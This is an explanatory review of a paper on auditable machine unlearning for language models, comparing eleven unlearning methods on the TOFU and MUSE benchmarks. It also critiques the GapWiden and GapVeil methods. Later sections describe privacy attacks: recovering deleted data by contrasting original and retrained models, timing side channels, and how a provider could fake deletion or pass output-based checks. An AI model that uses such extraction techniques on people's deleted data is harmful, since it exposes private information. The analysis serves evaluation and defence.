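People who ask a provider to delete their data may want evidence that it did so, and may also want the deletion kept secret from others. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, try to offer both for language models. Their idea relies on the provider having both the original and unlearned models, so it can compare how they treat deleted and retained data, while users see only the answers. The provider could therefore leave a strong trace of unlearning in the weights but keep it out of the answers.

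### The evidence as a drop in log-probability

The evidence is a statistic called the gap, which measures how much less likely the unlearned model finds an answer than the original model did. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{o}(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \log p_{u}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\right],$$

where $p_o$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities from the original and unlearned models. Here it is for two invented answers of two tokens each:

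| Answer | Token | Original model | Unlearned model | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | First | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| Forgotten | Second | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Retained | First | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Retained | Second | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The gap is 2.39 for the forgotten answer and 0.02 for the retained one. Auditability is the AUROC of this gap, the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one.

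Tiwary and colleagues also tried three statistics that compare the models' full next-token probabilities, and reported whichever of the four worked best for each method, model and forget set. They chose the best statistic using the same data they report, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

### Why the evidence shows in the answers

When a model gives the forgotten answer a much lower probability, it has to write something else instead. In the example, the original model starts with the right word 80% of the time and the unlearned model 2% of the time. The replacement is often easy to notice. One model trained with DPO replied that it wasn't sure it could answer, and one trained with gradient difference repeated "Literature" 200 times.

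To measure this leakage, the team asked each model about the forgotten authors and about invented authors who were never in the training data. They scored every reply for signs of refusal and repetition, and computed the AUROC of an attacker who uses these scores to pick out the forgotten authors. The leakage score is $2(1-\text{AUROC})$, capped at 1, so a score of 1 is meant to indicate safety and 0 means the attacker always succeeds.

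The forgetting and retention scores are based on content words that are in the true answer but not in the question. If an author writes historical fiction, for example, a reply about her genre should contain "historical" and "fiction". Retention is the share of these words that appear in replies about retained authors, and forgetting is the share missing from replies about forgotten authors.

This table compares eleven methods for making a Llama model with 3 billion weights forget 20 of TOFU's 200 fictional authors. Higher is better in every column. CEU, PDU, SatImp, UNDIAL and WGA are newer methods that mostly reweight the forget loss or reshape the model's output probabilities.

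| Method | Auditability | Leakage | Forgetting | Retention | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEU | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 | Auditability, forgetting, retention |
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.85 | Leakage |
| Gradient ascent | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Auditability, forgetting, retention |
| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.25 | Leakage, retention |
| NPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.22 | Retention |
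| PDU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.58 | Retention |
| RMU | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.54 | Leakage, retention |
| SatImp | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.66 | Auditability, forgetting, retention |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.66 | Retention |
| UNDIAL | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.55 | Retention |
| WGA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Leakage, retention |

Tiwary and colleagues also give gradient ascent, SatImp and SimNPO partial marks on the leakage test, and SimNPO partial marks on the forgetting test. No method passes all four tests.

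Auditability and leakage clearly conflict for gradient difference, RMU and WGA, which provide nearly perfect evidence of deletion but leak heavily. NPO, PDU and UNDIAL do well on both, though NPO may hide the forgotten authors partly by answering badly about everyone, since its retention is only 0.22.

The failures also depend on the setting. PDU's leakage score falls from 1.00 to 0.43 on the 8-billion-parameter model. When the 3-billion-parameter model was made to forget only two authors, SatImp nearly passed all four measures without further help, scoring 1.00 for auditability, 0.95 for leakage, 0.97 for forgetting and 0.86 for retention.

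### GapWiden: training the evidence into the weights

The first part of the proposed solution, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further when its auditability is too low. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\max(0,\; 6 - G)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[h(g_t)\big],$$

where $g_t$ is the drop in log-probability for a single token. The first term is a hinge loss. A forgotten answer with a gap of 2.39 costs 3.61, and one with a gap of 6 or more costs nothing. The second term uses the Huber loss $h$, which equals $g_t^2/2$ for drops smaller than 1 and grows in a straight line beyond that. It keeps the probability of each retained token close to its original value, and because it treats tokens separately, a rise in one cannot cancel a drop in another.

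On TOFU, the methods that needed this step were mostly CEU, gradient ascent and SatImp. It raised their auditability to about 1 but also made the unlearning easier to detect. The attacker's advantage (the distance of the AUROC from 0.5) rose from 0.10 to 0.30 for gradient ascent and from 0.11 to 0.26 for CEU.

A gap of 6 makes each token about 400 times less likely on average, which is probably a far larger drop than retraining would cause. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, adjusts the probability of an answer for its length, and the logarithm of that figure is the average log-probability per token. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports this probability for forgotten answers as about 0.93 in an original Llama 2 model and between 0.13 and 0.17 in a retrained one, a gap of roughly 2. This is a different model,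 and averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm understates the gap somewhat. Still, a properly retrained model might never reach GapWiden's target.

### GapVeil: answering with the original model

The second part, GapVeil, controls what users see:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system computes the draft's gap, using both models.
3. If the gap is below a threshold, the user receives the draft.
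4. Otherwise, the system bans the draft's content words, except those in the question, and the original model tries again, up to three more times.
5. If all four drafts fail, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

The unlearned model only helps to detect drafts that contain forgotten material, and never writes an answer. In one example, the original model had learned that an author's father was a nurse and his mother a civil engineer. When GapVeil used a SimNPO model as the detector, the reply gave their jobs as environmental scientist and dietitian.

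Banning the rejected words saves time by forcing the next draft to differ. Without the ban, if a share $Z$ of the original model's drafts would pass, the system would need $1/Z$ attempts on average. That is about one attempt when 99% of drafts pass, as might happen for a retained question, but 100 when only 1% pass. However, the fifth step can let a flagged draft reach the user.

### Gains and costs

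The table shows averages over the eleven methods, before and after adding GapVeil and, where needed, GapWiden. MUSE is a benchmark with separate tests on news and books.

| Test | Auditability | Leakage | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 8B model | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.96 |
| TOFU, 3B model | 0.91 → 1.00 | 0.77 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.72 |
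| TOFU, 1B model | 0.87 → 0.99 | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.31 → 0.50 |
| MUSE News, 7B model | 0.85 → 0.99 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.38 |
| MUSE Books, 7B model | 0.81 → 0.99 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.42 → 0.40 |

Retention improves on TOFU because the original model is answering again. On the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the eleven methods ended with the same retention score, 0.972. Gradient difference had reduced that model's retention to 0.016, but the damaged model still worked well enough as a detector to raise the score to 0.778.

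On MUSE News, retention fell by a third. Tiwary and colleagues explain that the forgotten material is as large as the retained material and shares many names and phrases with it, so GapVeil often rejects correct answers about retained material.

The way they set the threshold probably adds to this. They maximise 0.85 times the share of forgotten answers caught plus 0.15 times the share of retained answers let through. A threshold that catches 99% of forgotten answers and passes 80% of retained ones therefore scores 0.962, higher than the 0.956 for one that catches 95% and passes 99%, even though it wrongly rejects 20% of retained answers instead of 1%.

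GapVeil also makes the service slower and more expensive. The provider has to run two models, and a question about forgotten material can take four drafts instead of one, with a check after each. Users have to wait for a complete draft because the system can't compute the average gap until then. Tiwary and colleagues do not measure the delay.

The delay could reveal the deletion. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) describes a similar leak in speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Rejections change the response time, and *Speedbumps* (2026) notes that remote observers can use such differences to learn about users' queries. GapVeil rejects whole answers, so its delays should be much longer. The provider could hide them by making every answer take as long as the slowest one.

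### How well the answers hide the deletion

The leakage scores make GapVeil look safer than it is. An attacker with an AUROC of 0.35 gets a leakage score of 1, the same as one who guesses, but can reverse every decision and reach 0.65. When Tiwary and colleagues allowed for this, the attacker's advantage was still between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method. For gradient difference, this was a large improvement on 0.37, but the advantage against a retrained model should be about zero. The two sets of results also don't fully agree. WGA's leakage score of 0.97 with GapVeil implies an advantage of about 0.01, but the separate test gives 0.15.

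An attacker can also ask several questions about the same person, and TOFU has 20 about each author. If the abnormality scores were independent and normally distributed, averaging them over all 20 questions would raise the AUROC from 0.61–0.65 to 0.89–0.96. Answers about one person are not independent, so the actual increase would be smaller.

The published examples contain signs that the attack didn't test for. Elvin Mammadov becomes "Elin", Nikolai Abilov becomes "Nikon", and several answers stop in the middle of a sentence. The ban may cause the misspellings by removing pieces of a name that the model would normally use. The leakage test checks for refusals and repetition, so it would miss the misspellings, but a person who knew how GapVeil works could search for them.

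### Is the data removed or only filtered?

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing data's influence on a model from suppressing it in the outputs. They count output filters as suppression and argue that suppression can't replace removal, though it may be enough for some legal purposes. By this standard, GapVeil is a filter, because the model that writes the answers was trained on the deleted data and hasn't changed.

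Tiwary and colleagues reply that GapWiden embeds the deletion in the weights, where it should resist attempts to recover the data, and that GapVeil only masks the visible signs. But those weights belong to the detector, and the original model still contains the data. The provider can't delete the original model, because GapVeil needs it to write answers and compute the gap. To repeat the audit later, the provider would also have to keep the deleted questions and answers, which is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to erase them.

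The filter can also let a fact through in different words. The original model had learned that several academic courses use an author's books. With GapVeil, the reply was that institutions around the world use them as textbooks. The forgetting score is calculated from the words in the reply, so the new wording counts as forgetting even though much of the information is still there.

In other cases, GapVeil replaces the truth with a falsehood, as MEOW does, and this carries the same risks for real people. When asked whether a geologist who teaches at the University of Karachi has a formal teaching position, it replied that she has no ties to any educational institution.

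### Whom should the evidence convince?

A high auditability score shows the provider that the unlearned model treats the data marked for deletion differently from the retained data. The provider can use it as an internal check, for instance to catch a deletion that failed because of a software error. The score is much weaker evidence for the person who asked for the deletion, because the provider trains the model to satisfy the statistic, computes the score and chooses which model to deploy. A provider could produce a perfect score and then deploy the original model with no filter.

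The score also does not measure how large the gap is. Tang and colleagues consider a dishonest provider who carries out only part of an unlearning update. If a full update gives every forgotten answer a gap of about 3, a tenth of the update might give gaps of about 0.3. As long as the gaps for retained answers stay below that, auditability is still 1.

Tang and colleagues also prove that, for a class of simple models, an outside auditor who relies only on queries can't catch such a provider without learning who is in the retain set. Tiwary and colleagues avoid this problem by making the provider the auditor, since it already has the data, but this means their audit includes no outside check.

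Outsiders could check the provider's answers, but GapVeil changes only those answers, and Zhou and colleagues showed that such changes easily pass output-based checks. Their test, RUV, would probably detect a change in the unlearned model, but not in the model that generates the answers.

Cryptography offers stronger evidence. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), the provider retrains the model without the deleted data and proves it. *ZK-APEX* (2025) instead proves that someone applied an agreed unlearning step to a particular model. Both fit Thudi and colleagues' conclusion that a provider can only prove which algorithm it ran. A similar proof could show that a provider computed the gap honestly, but not that the old model is gone. *ZK-APEX* explicitly leaves the deletion of old weights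 out of scope.

Tiwary and colleagues call their definition of auditability a starting point and say that researchers and regulators still need to agree on a standard. They also point out that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate the deletion to an outside observer. That is a good reason to design evidence into the process, but an outsider still has to be able to check it.

### What someone with both models would see

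Anyone who has both models can use the audit as an attack. They can ask the original model about many people, compute the gap for each answer, and look for the largest gaps. They can also get the deleted facts from the original model. Auditability is then roughly the attack's success rate, and a score of 1 means that the gap perfectly separates forgotten answers from retained ones.

Having both models can help an attacker even after full retraining. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, gave an attacker the first half of each deleted text and access to the original and retrained models. To choose the next token, the attacker uses the score

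$$\log p_{\text{retrained}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{retrained}}),$$

where a value of $w$ above 1 exaggerates the difference between the models. Suppose the original model gives "Seoul" a probability of 0.6 and "Busan" 0.3, while the retrained model gives them 0.2 and 0.4. The original model prefers "Seoul" by two to one. With $w = 2$, the preference becomes eight to one.

For the small language model Phi-1.5 on MUSE, this raised the share of texts that the attacker completed exactly from 10% with the original model alone to 22%. For Llama 2 on TOFU, the share rose from 9% to 13%. Wu and colleagues did not test GapWiden, but its much larger gap should at least make it easier to tell which texts the provider deleted.

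Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They assume that the provider keeps all its weights secret and warn that using the method on open-weight models would carry "severe privacy risks". Secrecy is also harder to maintain with GapVeil than with ordinary unlearning, where the provider can delete the original model once the unlearned one is ready. GapVeil uses both models for as long as it runs, so a single breach could expose both.
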